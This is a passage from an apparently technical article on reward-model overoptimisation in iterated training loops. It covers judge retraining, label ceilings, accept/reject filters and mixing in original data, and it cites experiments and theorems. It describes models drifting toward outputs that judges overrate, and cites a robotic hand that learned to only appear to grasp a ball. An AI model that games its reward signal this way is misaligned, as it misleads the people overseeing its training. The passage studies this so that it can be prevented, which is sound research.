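The second result is the most useful for judges. If two judges agree on some top output, any other output that only one of them wrongly puts at the top disappears. An error survives if it puts the same output at the top for both judges, as it would with two judges from one line.

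In the third result, the owner gains an advantage by choosing first, but this depends on how the public's choices are fed back into training. If each selection fully determines what the next one draws from, and there are many candidates, the two scores add up and the order doesn't matter. Suppose the owner scores a short, a medium and a long kettle answer 10, 9 and 5, while the public scores them 5, 9 and 10. The medium answer wins because it has the highest total, although it is neither selector's favourite, whereas under the theorem only the short one would remain.

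An experiment with GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, leaves the question open because *The Alignment Game* gives two different ranges for the text length the owner preferred. The public preferred texts of five or six words, and the average length settled at around four. That is a compromise if the owner preferred one to three words, as the paper states in one place, but it falls within the owner's range if that range was three to four, as the paper states in another.

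Falahati and colleagues also prove that when the two sets of top outputs differ, no loop of this kind can do all of the following:

- keep some outputs that only the owner puts at the top and some that only the public does;
- give both selectors equal influence;
- reach the same result from any starting model.

The additive case suggests that a developer can slow the gap's growth by alternating between judges from two unrelated lines. Suppose each line's persistent error has a variance of 0.25 and is independent of the other's, and the remaining variances are as in the first example. After ten alternating rounds, true value has still risen by 10. Each line's persistent error accumulates over only five rounds, so the latest judge's gap is 2.25 instead of 3.5, and it grows half as fast.

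## Retraining the judge on new human labels

New human labels add information about what people want, whereas alternating between unrelated lines of judges only slows the growth of shared errors. A label here is one person's decision about which of two answers is better. In each round, people compare answers from the current model, the developer trains a new judge on their decisions, and that judge scores the next batch of answers.

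The new labels mainly reduce extremal error, which comes from outputs unlike those the judge was trained on. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a critical analysis of training with human feedback, explains that judges become unreliable at high scores because they were trained on the initial model's outputs, few of which deserved a high score. Labels on current outputs extend the judge's training data to cover such outputs, but collecting them every round is slow and expensive.

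In the earlier kettle example, the judge kept rewarding extra length beyond 300 words, and by round two the model was writing 400-word answers. Suppose people compare some of these answers and usually prefer a 350-word answer to a 450-word one. A judge trained on their choices learns to score long answers lower as they get longer. Selection then moves the length back towards 300 words, the best length, instead of up to 600.

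Retraining the judge on new human labels only works while the model's answers still vary. If every answer had almost exactly 400 words, no comparison between them could show that shorter ones are better.

### What the scaling formula predicts

Gao and colleagues extended their reinforcement learning formula to loops that retrain the judge. With a single judge, true value at distance d = √KL is d·(α − β·log d), where α governs the early rise and β the later decline. Now suppose k judges share the distance equally, so that each guides the model over d/k. The extension assumes that:

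- α and β are the same for every judge;
- distances add up, so k steps of d/k take the model a distance d from the base model.

Each judge then contributes (d/k)·(α − β·log(d/k)). Multiplying by k and writing log(d/k) as log d − log k gives

true value = d·(α − β·log d + β·log k).

Retraining therefore adds β·d·log k. Each new judge puts the model back on the steep early part of the curve, before the gains shrink. The table uses the same invented constants as before (α = 1, β = 0.3, and 2 units of distance per round).

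| Round | Distance d | True value, unchanged judge | True value, new judge every round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 3.1 | 7.9 |
| 10 | 20 | 2.0 | 15.8 |
| 15 | 30 | −0.6 | 23.8 |

When the judge is retrained every round, true value rises by 1.58 points each round and never peaks. Less frequent retraining gives part of the benefit. After ten rounds, true value is 11.7 with retraining every two rounds and 6.2 with retraining every five.

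Log k multiplies only β, so retraining does not reduce the losses reflected in α, which Gao and colleagues attribute to regressional error. If random error accounts for half of the early rise in one judge's scores, it also accounts for half of the rise under the next judge. Replacing a judge with another of the same quality does not reduce that error, though training each judge on more labels might.

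The formula also cannot hold for every number of judges, k. For the same total distance of 10, it predicts a true value of 10 with ten judges, 16.9 with a hundred and 23.8 with a thousand. The extra gains come from the very start of the curve, where the formula is least reliable. Gao and colleagues expected it to fail below some minimum distance per judge, and left both assumptions for later work to test.

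### Four rounds with retrained judges

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran such a test in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. They trained a model with 410 million parameters, using judges with 70 or 160 million parameters. In each of four rounds, the current model wrote two answers to each of 1,000 instructions, and a gold reward model with 7 billion parameters labelled one as better. They trained a new judge on these labels, then used reinforcement learning to train the model on the judge's scores for 6,000 steps. They ran most settings with eight random seeds and one with four.

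Retraining greatly reduced overoptimisation. In the first round, true value fell sharply and turned negative once the KL divergence passed about 200 nats. By the fourth round, true value stayed positive at such divergences with every method of combining the labels. But some overoptimisation remained in every setting, and the gains levelled off after about three rounds.

Average scores also hid part of the remaining error. Wolf and colleagues put the judge's and the gold model's scores on the same scale and compared their full distributions. In every round, the distributions moved apart again at high KL divergence. The very high scores that matter most for selection may therefore remain unreliable even when the averages are close.

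#### Old labels remain useful

Judges performed best when trained on all the labels collected so far. Training on only the newest labels worked less well, even though those labels were for the outputs most like the current model's. A third method sampled labels from every round but kept the total number constant. It did only slightly better than using the newest labels alone, which suggests that pooling labels across rounds helped mainly by providing more data.

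The small number of labels per round may have made this advantage larger. Gao and colleagues found that judges trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Wolf and colleagues collected 1,000 per round, so a judge trained on the pooled labels had 4,000 by the end. The two studies used different models and data, so the same threshold may not apply. Still, a developer with 100,000 labels per round might gain less from keeping the old ones.

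With pooling, the time needed to train each judge grows with the number of rounds. Combining the old judges instead of their data was less effective. With 70-million-parameter judges, averaging neither the judges' scores nor their parameters clearly beat using the latest judge alone. With 160-million-parameter judges, by round four, averaging the scores or taking the lowest score worked nearly as well as pooling.

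#### Where each round should start

The most reliable approach was to restart from the base model in every round. The developer discards the latest model and keeps only its labelled answers, so any improvement carries over through the judge. This prevents damage from accumulating, but it limits the final model to what one round of training can achieve.

Continuing from the latest model gave much worse results. After a second round of overoptimisation, average true value stayed at or below zero in rounds three and four. A loop that combined labels in the same way but restarted from the base model improved every round, so the starting point made the difference. Wolf and colleagues attribute the failure to the model's answers becoming less varied during prolonged training. Even an accurate judge is of little use if the model keeps writing nearly the same answer.

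They also tried starting each round from a model partway between the previous round's starting model and its final model. This steadily improved average results but did not fix the runs with the worst overoptimisation.

These results contradict the assumption that α and β stay constant. If they were constant, continuing from the latest model would add the same amount of true value every round, even after a bad one. In the experiment, later judges could not undo the earlier damage. The formula does not cover restarting, because each round begins at distance zero and the distances never add up. When training continued from the latest model, KL divergence accumulated, but Wolf and colleagues did not test whether its square root adds up as the formula requires.

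The rounds were also long. A divergence of 200 nats is a distance of about 14, seven times the step in the table above. With the table's constants, a single judge's curve peaks at a distance of 10.3, so a step of 14 would go past the peak. Shorter rounds might have left the model in a better state for the next judge. Wolf and colleagues recommend early stopping for any loop that doesn't restart from the base model.

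Theory doesn't guarantee that such a loop settles down either. A judge is stable if training a model on its scores, labelling the new outputs and retraining the judge on those labels gives the same judge again. A known theorem shows that repeated retraining converges steadily to a stable judge if small changes in the judge cause only small changes in the model's outputs. Wolf and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning generally breaks this condition. Best-of-4 can break it too, because it picks the highest-scoring output however small its lead.

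### When correcting one error exposes another

Human labels cover outputs the model has already written, so retraining can correct the judge's error only after selection has begun to favour it. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) argue in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* that this delay can keep a training loop from ever reaching good outputs. By the time retraining has corrected the judge's scores for one kind of output, the model has shifted to another kind that the judge has not been trained on.

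They tested this in an artificial setting where each output was a list of ten numbers and true value had a single sharp peak. The judge, a small neural network, received five new outputs with their exact true values in each of 4,000 rounds and trained on the 50 most recent. The model at first moved towards the peak, but then drifted away and ended far from it, even though the judge had received 20,000 correct labels.

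Increasing the judge's two hidden layers from 32 to 256 units each largely eliminated the failure. The small judge also came close to the peak when it kept training on every label collected so far, which agrees with Wolf and colleagues' finding that pooling helps. Keeping the latest 500 labels instead of 50 did not reliably prevent the failure. A judge that is too simple may fit the newest outputs only by becoming less accurate about older ones, and selection can then return to those older outputs.

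Gauthier and colleagues also propose a way to use the corrections themselves. Suppose the judge learns from an output's exact true value. One small training step then changes the output's score by about

−η · g · X,

where X is the judge's error, η is the learning rate and g is a positive number that measures how easily training can change this score. A falling score therefore suggests that the judge had overrated the output. The method adds a multiple of the latest change to each candidate's score, so that answers whose scores have just fallen are less likely to win. It assumes that a judge that has just lowered its score for some output was probably still overrating it. This needs no labels beyond those that the loop already collects.

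They tried a version for pairwise comparisons in a best-of-8 loop with Llama 3.2 1B. After 500 steps with one request each, another model compared the trained model's answers to 817 factual questions with those from an ordinary loop. The corrected loop won 242 comparisons, lost 201 and tied 374. A version that used the labelling model's own preferences to calculate the judge's error won 440 and lost 256. The gain without that extra information was small. Because the experiment compared the loops only with each other, it does not show whether either made its base model worse.

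### How much improvement a set of labels can support

A developer could avoid some of these failures and still run out of information. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* proves an upper limit on how much any use of a fixed set of comparisons can raise true value:

gain ≤ σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The symbols have these meanings:

- the gain is the rise in average true value over the base model;
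- σ is the standard deviation of true value among all possible answers;
- K is the largest permitted KL divergence from the base model, in nats;
- M is the number of comparisons;
- p is the chance that a given answer suits a given request, so a higher p makes labels from one request more useful for others.

The theorem makes three simplifying assumptions. The answers' true values are independent draws from the same normal distribution, the base model chooses among suitable answers without regard to their value, and whoever chooses the pairs to compare doesn't know the answers' values or which request will come next.

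The proof derives two limits, the first from the KL divergence. For any positive number t, a model within K nats of the base model can gain at most K/t + tσ²/2. This limit is smallest when t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).

The second limit depends on the number of labelled answers. M comparisons cover at most 2M different answers and give no information about the rest, so the expected value of each remaining answer is the average. The best possible policy picks the most valuable labelled answer that suits the request, or an unlabelled one if all the suitable labelled answers are below average. On average, at most 2pM labelled answers are suitable, and the expected gain from picking the best of them is at most σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)). The actual gain cannot exceed either limit.

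With σ = p = 1, 100,000 labels give a ceiling of 4.94 standard deviations. Doubling the number of labels raises the ceiling only to 5.08, and raising it by a full standard deviation would take about 23 million labels. The ceiling matters only if the loop selects strongly. Even with an error-free judge, and with each model copying the selected answers exactly, it would take eleven rounds of best-of-4 to pass 4.94.

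#### The experiment

To test the predicted growth, the same work used a 70-billion-parameter gold model to label up to 300,000 pairs of answers to 1,000 requests. It trained judges with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on different numbers of these labels. Each judge then selected from up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new requests, which is about as much selection as six and a half rounds of best-of-4. Each judge's result was its peak, the highest average gold score at any number of candidates.

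The next table shows how well different growth patterns fitted the peaks for the smallest judge, where a perfect fit would score 1.

| Peak true value grows in proportion to | Fit (R²) |
|---|---|
| √(log M) | 0.992 |
| log M | 0.990 |
| √M | 0.803 |
| M | 0.571 |

The results clearly rule out the two faster patterns, but for this judge they barely distinguish √(log M) from log M. The evidence for √(log M) over log M was stronger for the larger judges. The pattern also roughly held when random noise flipped about a third of the labels. The gold scores did not follow an exact bell curve for any of the four requests examined.

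Each fit had two adjustable constants, so the experiment supports diminishing returns but not the ceiling's exact height. Finding each peak also relied on the gold model, which a real developer would not have when deciding when to stop. The judges selected answers only once, and nobody trained a new model on the selections, so the experiment provides little evidence about retraining itself.

#### Rounds that add no labels

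Adding rounds without new labels increases K but not M. Once K exceeds log(1 + 2pM), further rounds cannot raise the ceiling. This holds for any method that learns only from the existing labels, including one where a judge trained on them labels new answers to train the next judge. With p = 1 and 100,000 labels, the threshold is 12.2 nats, which best-of-4 with exact copying reaches in its tenth round.

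A developer may still get closer to the ceiling without new data. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) retrains the judge on old labels but gives more weight to labels for responses that resemble the current model's outputs. This made the judge more accurate on current outputs and led to a better final model, whereas ordinary training stagnated.

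However, reweighting soon runs short of relevant labels. For the old comparisons to represent pairs from the current model exactly, each must be weighted by the product of two ratios, one for each answer's current frequency divided by its original frequency. Under best-of-4 with exact copying, a few comparisons come to account for most of the total weight. By the usual measure of effective sample size, 100,000 original comparisons are equivalent to about 19,000 after one round, 1,500 after two and 96 after three.

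The theorem assumes that the pairs are chosen without knowledge of their value. It does not directly cover a loop that collects new labels on the model's current outputs, because earlier labels have influenced which answers the model now writes. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* leaves this case to future work.

In its simplified world, though, the counting argument would still apply, because labels on some answers give no information about the value of others. Choosing pairs based on earlier results would only make it easier to find the best labelled answer. With error-free labels and p = 1, the proof's method compares every pair among 447 answers, using about 100,000 comparisons to gain about 3.0 standard deviations. With the same number of comparisons, a knockout tournament could find the best of 100,001 answers and gain about 4.4 standard deviations.

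The formula for retrained judges predicts a much larger gain than the simplified world allows. With the invented constants, the formula predicts that five judges raise true value by 7.9. If each judge added 100,000 labels, the ceiling in the simplified world would be 5.3. The two results are in the same units because Gao and colleagues scaled true value to a standard deviation of one.

Real judges could exceed that ceiling because they generalise. If a judge learns from a few labelled answers about kettles that safety warnings matter, it can recognise a good answer that nobody has labelled. A judge built from a language model can also recognise good answers to some extent before it is trained on any labels. But the formula doesn't include the number of labels each judge receives, so its steady gains don't show what a small batch can achieve.

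### Errors in the labels themselves

None of these experiments used new human labels. Gao and colleagues, Wolf and colleagues and *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* all took labels from a fixed gold model and treated that model's scores as the truth. Gauthier and colleagues used a frozen copy of Llama 3.2 1B in their language-model experiment, and labeled as better whichever answer that model gave the higher probability. The experiments therefore test whether a retrained judge can keep agreeing with its source of labels, but not whether the labels match what people want.

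Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their work, since people may choose an answer that only appears to do what they asked. They cite an earlier case in which a robotic hand trained on human feedback learned to look as if it were grasping a ball.

The reversed labels in the noise experiment are a milder problem than a preference shared by the human labellers, because random mistakes largely cancel out over many comparisons. If the labellers shared a preference for a confident tone, every new judge would learn it from their labels. It would act as persistent error even if the judges were not built from the same model, and collecting more labels would not remove it. Testing the judge on held-out labels would not reveal it either, because those labels would favour the same confident answers.

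## Mixing in original data and filtering by accept or reject

New human labels cannot correct an error that the labellers share. Two other changes to the loop need no new labels and limit how far an unchanged judge's errors can shift the model. The judge can accept outputs that are close to what it expects and reject the rest, or the developer can add a fixed share of original data to every round's training set.

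### A filter with a centre

*Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) analyses the first kind of loop in linear regression, where a model predicts a number y from a list of inputs x. The true relation is y = x·θ* plus noise, and the model first estimates the coefficients θ* from a small set of real examples. In each round, the model generates new examples from its estimate, a judge accepts or rejects each one, and the next model learns only from the accepted examples.

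The judge has its own estimate of the coefficients, θc, and accepts an example if

|y − x·θc| ≤ r‖x‖ + σc.

To be accepted, y must be close enough to the judge's prediction. The number r sets how strict the judge is, and σc allows for noise. The judge's bias is the distance between θc and θ*.

The same thing happens with a single number, such as answer length. Suppose kettle answers are best at 300 words, but a judge accepts anything from 250 to 450 words, a range centred on 350. Answer lengths vary around the model's average with a standard deviation of 100 words, and the next model's average is the average length of the accepted answers. If the base model averages 200 words, the average rises to 311, 339, 347 and 349 words in the first four rounds. It moves toward 350 because the filter removes more short answers than long ones when the average is below 350, and more long ones when it is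 above.

Theorem 4.1 of Yi and colleagues shows that the model always approaches the judge's centre in this way. After k rounds, the average squared distance between the model's coefficients and the judge's is at most

ρ^(2k) · (squared distance at the start) + a noise term,

where ρ is less than 1. The noise term vanishes if the number of accepted examples grows without limit from round to round. The model's final error then equals the judge's bias, however many rounds follow.

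The judge's strictness affects only how fast the average length approaches 350 words. In the kettle example ρ is 0.29, so each round removes at least 71% of the remaining distance. Accepting answers of 100 to 600 words, a range with the same centre, guarantees a reduction of only 9% per round. If the judge accepts just 100 answers per round, the stricter loop's average keeps varying randomly around 350, with a standard deviation of about 6 words.

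The result depends on the models always generating examples with the same amount of noise, so that every batch contains some the judge rejects. If a model copied the accepted answers exactly, the judge would accept all its answers in round two, and their average length would stay at 311 words.

### Why the first rounds help

The kettle model came closest to the best length after one round and then moved away from it. Yi and colleagues explain such early gains as a trade-off between variance and bias. When a base model is trained on few real examples, its estimate depends heavily on which examples they were. The filter reduces this variance by pulling estimates that are too high or too low towards the same centre, but it also pulls them towards the judge's mistake.

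Their Theorem 3.1 predicts how one round changes the error. For example, suppose a model estimates an average from 100 real examples and then retrains on 800 accepted ones, with a judge that accepts anything within one standard deviation of its centre. If the judge is unbiased, the formula predicts that one round reduces the mean squared error by about 88%. The round still helps if the judge's centre is off by less than about 0.13 standard deviations.

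The requirement is stricter over many rounds. The trained model ends up better than the base model only if the judge's bias is smaller than the base model's typical error, which is 0.10 standard deviations here. A judge with a bias of 0.12 would therefore improve the model in the first round but eventually make it worse than the base model.

### Filters that never settle

The loop settles because the judge rejects outputs on both sides of its centre. Yi and colleagues also prove that if the accepted range has only one boundary, the model's average eventually passes any level. The table compares three rules in the kettle example, again with a constant standard deviation of 100 words.

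| Round | Accept 250 to 450 words | Accept 250 words or more | Keep the longest of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| 1 | 311 | 314 | 303 |
| 2 | 339 | 358 | 406 |
| 3 | 347 | 384 | 509 |
| 5 | 350 | 415 | 715 |

With the one-sided filter, the drift slows because most answers soon pass, but it never stops. Choosing the longest answer adds 103 words in every round. A judge that always gives more points for more of some feature has the same effect, and the model stops drifting only when it reaches a limit on the possible outputs, such as a maximum length. Accepting or rejecting outputs is therefore not enough to stop the drift. The judge must also reject outputs that have too much of the feature, or use a numerical score that peaks at 350 words.

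### Experiments with digits and news summaries

Yi and colleagues tested the loop on MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits. They trained an image generator on only 500 real images and used a second network, trained to tell real images from generated ones, as the judge. In each round, they kept the 10% of generated images of each digit that the judge scored as most realistic, and retrained the generator on those.

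The measure of quality was Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is lower for better generators. After 40 rounds, the best generator reached an FID of 21.17, close to the 17.56 of a generator trained on all 60,000 real images. Without filtering, quality deteriorated severely. Much of the improvement probably came from the judge's knowledge, because the strongest judge had also trained on 60,000 real images. With weaker judges, the gains stopped early or reversed. When the generator also started with all 60,000 images, filtering prevented deterioration but no longer improved the FID.

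Another measure, the negative evidence lower bound, improved for the first 10 to 15 rounds and then worsened, as the theory predicts. This loss is high when a generator accounts poorly for unseen real images. After 50 rounds it was about 111, compared with 92.12 for the generator trained on all the real images. Adding more generated images per round sped up the early improvement but led to a similar final value.

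The other experiment used SmolLM2-135M, a language model with 135 million parameters, to summarise news articles from the XSUM dataset. The researchers first fine-tuned it on 12.5% of the training set. In each of 15 rounds, the model summarised the training articles, and the researchers kept the 12.5% of summaries that shared the most words with human-written ones. Word overlap on test articles rose in the early rounds and then levelled off, while a model retrained without filtering stayed near its starting score.

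That plateau may have occurred because the model wrote only one summary per article, so the judge could choose between articles but not between summaries of the same article. Bias in the judge is a less likely explanation, because the judge and the test used the same measure.

Both experiments kept a top-ranked share of outputs instead of accepting everything within a range. They support the predicted pattern of early gains followed by a plateau, but they do not test the two-sided rule that guarantees it.

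### How accurate a filter needs to be

Earlier work asked when filtering helps at all in a single round. Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, studied a task with two possible labels, where a generator gives the wrong label with probability p. The judge accepts a share φ of the right labels and a share ψ of the wrong ones. They prove that, with unlimited data, a model trained on the accepted labels becomes perfectly accurate if

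p < 1/(1 + ψ/φ)

and gets every label wrong if p is above that threshold. The condition simply means that more right labels than wrong ones pass the filter.

Zhou's self-judging experiment, described earlier, would have failed this test before training began. The judge accepted 96% of right answers and 65% of wrong ones, which gives a threshold of 0.60, but the model was wrong 79% of the time. The theorem doesn't strictly apply to mathematics questions, because they have many possible wrong answers, but this result is consistent with the flat accuracy Zhou found.

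Feng and colleagues also trained a small transformer on 200,000 examples to calculate the eigenvalues of 5 × 5 matrices. They counted a prediction as correct if it was within 1% of the true values, and the model was right about 20% of the time. A new model trained on 10 million of the first model's unfiltered predictions did worse than the first model, whereas filtering the predictions with a perfect judge nearly doubled accuracy.

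They then used judges that accepted every correct prediction and a chosen share of the wrong ones. The new model beat the generator once the threshold 1/(1 + ψ/φ) reached about 0.65, so the judge could accept up to about 54% of wrong predictions. Because the generator was wrong about 80% of the time, the formula required about 0.80. This was too pessimistic here, perhaps because wrong predictions differ from one another and partly cancel out in training.

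A model that does a task better is not always a better judge of it. In a summarisation test by Feng and colleagues, Llama 3 wrote better summaries than Llama 2, but using Llama 3 to select among Llama 2's summaries worked no better than choosing at random.

### Adding original data in every round

Filtering around a centre requires a judge that can recognise too much of a good thing. Adding original data works with any judge. Ferbach and colleagues analysed such a loop alongside the one that trains only on selected outputs. Each new model learns from a mixture:

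pₜ₊₁(x) = 1/(1 + λ) · p₀(x) + λ/(1 + λ) · pₜ(x) · H(x).

Here λ is the number of selected outputs per original example, and H(x) is the factor by which selection alone changes an output's probability. With λ = 0.5, two thirds of the training data are original in every round. The original data can be written by humans or saved from the base model's outputs. The calculations assume that the original data have the same distribution as the base model's outputs.

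Theorem 2.3 shows that the loop still raises the judge's scores. In every round after the start, the average of e^U exceeds the base model's by at least

λ/(1 + λ)³ · (K − 1)/K · (variance of e^U) / e^M,

where K is the number of candidates, M is the highest score, and the variance is over the base model's outputs. This guarantee is weak. If 10% of the base model's outputs score 1 and the rest score 0, then with K = 2 and λ = 0.5 it ensures only that the share scoring 1 rises to 10.4%. In the actual calculation the share settles at 12.5%.

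Theorem 2.4 shows that if λ is below 1/(K − 1), the model's KL divergence from the original data never exceeds −ln(1 − λ(K − 1)), however many rounds the developer runs.

Ferbach and colleagues repeated their CIFAR-10 experiment with λ = 0.5, again using a classifier's confidence as the score. The ten image classes stayed about equally common, whereas without original data they had become steadily more uneven. The average score rose and then levelled off.

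### A limit on how common any output can become

The proof of Theorem 2.4 contains a stronger result than the theorem itself. Let Rₜ be the largest ratio pₜ(x)/p₀(x) for any output, so that R₀ = 1. Selection from K candidates can make an output at most K times as common in one round. The mixture therefore gives

Rₜ₊₁ ≤ (1 + λK·Rₜ)/(1 + λ).

Now set both ratios equal to a fixed value R. Then R(1 + λ) = 1 + λK·R, which gives

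R = 1/(1 − λ(K − 1)).

If Rₜ is at most R, then so is Rₜ₊₁. The ratio starts at 1, which is below R, so no output can ever become more than R times as common as it was in the original data. With K = 2 and λ = 0.5, R is 2. The limit on the ratio is 1.33 after one round, 1.56 after two and 1.70 after three, and it approaches 2. The argument also covers best-of-n, because an output becomes at most n times as common in each round.

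Theorem 2.4 follows because KL divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio, so it cannot exceed ln R, which equals −ln(1 − λ(K − 1)). In this example the limit is ln 2, or 0.69 nats.

Limiting the ratio to R restricts heavy-tailed error, which a limit on KL divergence cannot do. Each output's contribution to the average of a nonnegative quantity grows by at most a factor of R, so the average does too. The average error therefore stays below R times the average of the base model's positive errors, as long as that average is finite.

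With the earlier Pareto errors (index 3, shifted to average zero), the average error can reach at most 0.39 if no output can more than double in probability. A model reaches that maximum by writing only the half of the base model's outputs that the judge overrates most. If the only constraint is a KL limit of 0.69 nats, the average error can be arbitrarily large.

The same reasoning limits how far true value can fall, whatever mistakes the judge makes. At worst, the loop produces a model that writes only the worse half of the base model's outputs. If true values follow a bell curve, that model's average is 0.80 standard deviations below the base model's.

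Zhao and colleagues prove that when λ is below 1/(K − 1), the loop also converges to the same final model from any starting model. With K = 2 and λ = 0.5, the distance to that model shrinks by at least a third in each round. Under the e^score rule, if the judge's scores are never wrong by more than η points, the errors change the final probability of any set of outputs by at most η/2 in this example. An error of 0.1 points therefore moves at most 5% of the probability, whereas without original data it could replace every output the final model writes.

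All of this assumes exact copying. The derivation puts no limit on new kinds of answer that a fine-tuned model may write.

### When the share of original data is too small

The limit R becomes infinite when λ reaches 1/(K − 1). To stay below that point, original data must make up more than half of the mix for best-of-2, three quarters for best-of-4 and seven eighths for best-of-8.

With less original data, the scores of some of the model's outputs can keep rising. Suppose a best-of-4 loop uses equal amounts of original and selected data (λ = 1). An output near the top of the range wins almost every draw it enters, so selection makes it four times as common. Mixing halves that, so the output still becomes about twice as common each round. If scores have no ties and no upper limit, about 46% of the model's outputs eventually belong to a group whose scores keep rising, while the rest stay close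 to the original data. With Pareto errors, that group's scores grow by a factor of about 1.26 per round, compared with 1.6 without original data.

Biologists know a similar effect from a 1978 model of evolution by John Kingman, in which mutation plays the part of original data. Dereich and Mörters (2012), in *Emergence of condensation in Kingman's model of selection and mutation*, describe how a fixed share of a population gathers at the highest possible fitness when mutation is too rare. Kingman's model selects in proportion to fitness, as the e^score rule does with many candidates. Let x be an output's e^U divided by the highest possible value. The share that gathers at the top is then

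1 − (share of original data) · (average of 1/(1 − x) over the original data),

if this is positive. When the average is 2, for example, 20% original data leaves 60% of the outputs at the top score. For the e^score rule with a fixed number of candidates, Zhao and colleagues leave open whether the loop always converges when λ is 1/(K − 1) or more.

### What the limit costs

The limit on the ratio applies to good outputs as well as overrated ones. The table shows best-of-2 loops that run for any number of rounds. The third column of numbers uses the Pareto errors above. The last column gives the final improvement with an error-free judge when true values follow a standard bell curve.

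| λ | Share of original data | Limit on the ratio | Highest possible average error | Final gain in true value, error-free judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 80% | 1.33 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| 0.5 | 67% | 2 | 0.39 | 0.29 |
| 0.9 | 53% | 10 | 1.73 | 0.59 |

A single round of best-of-2 without original data would gain 0.56, so even with λ = 0.9, endless rounds gain little more than one ordinary round. The possible error is also more than four times as large as with λ = 0.5. Restarting from the base model in every round has a similar drawback.

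Other protections can preserve more of the improvement if the developer knows enough about the judge. In the earlier best-of-4 loop with Pareto errors, stopping at the right round or choosing the right cap gained about 1.2. Choosing λ requires knowing only the number of candidates, so mixing in original data is most useful when nobody knows what kind of errors the judge makes.
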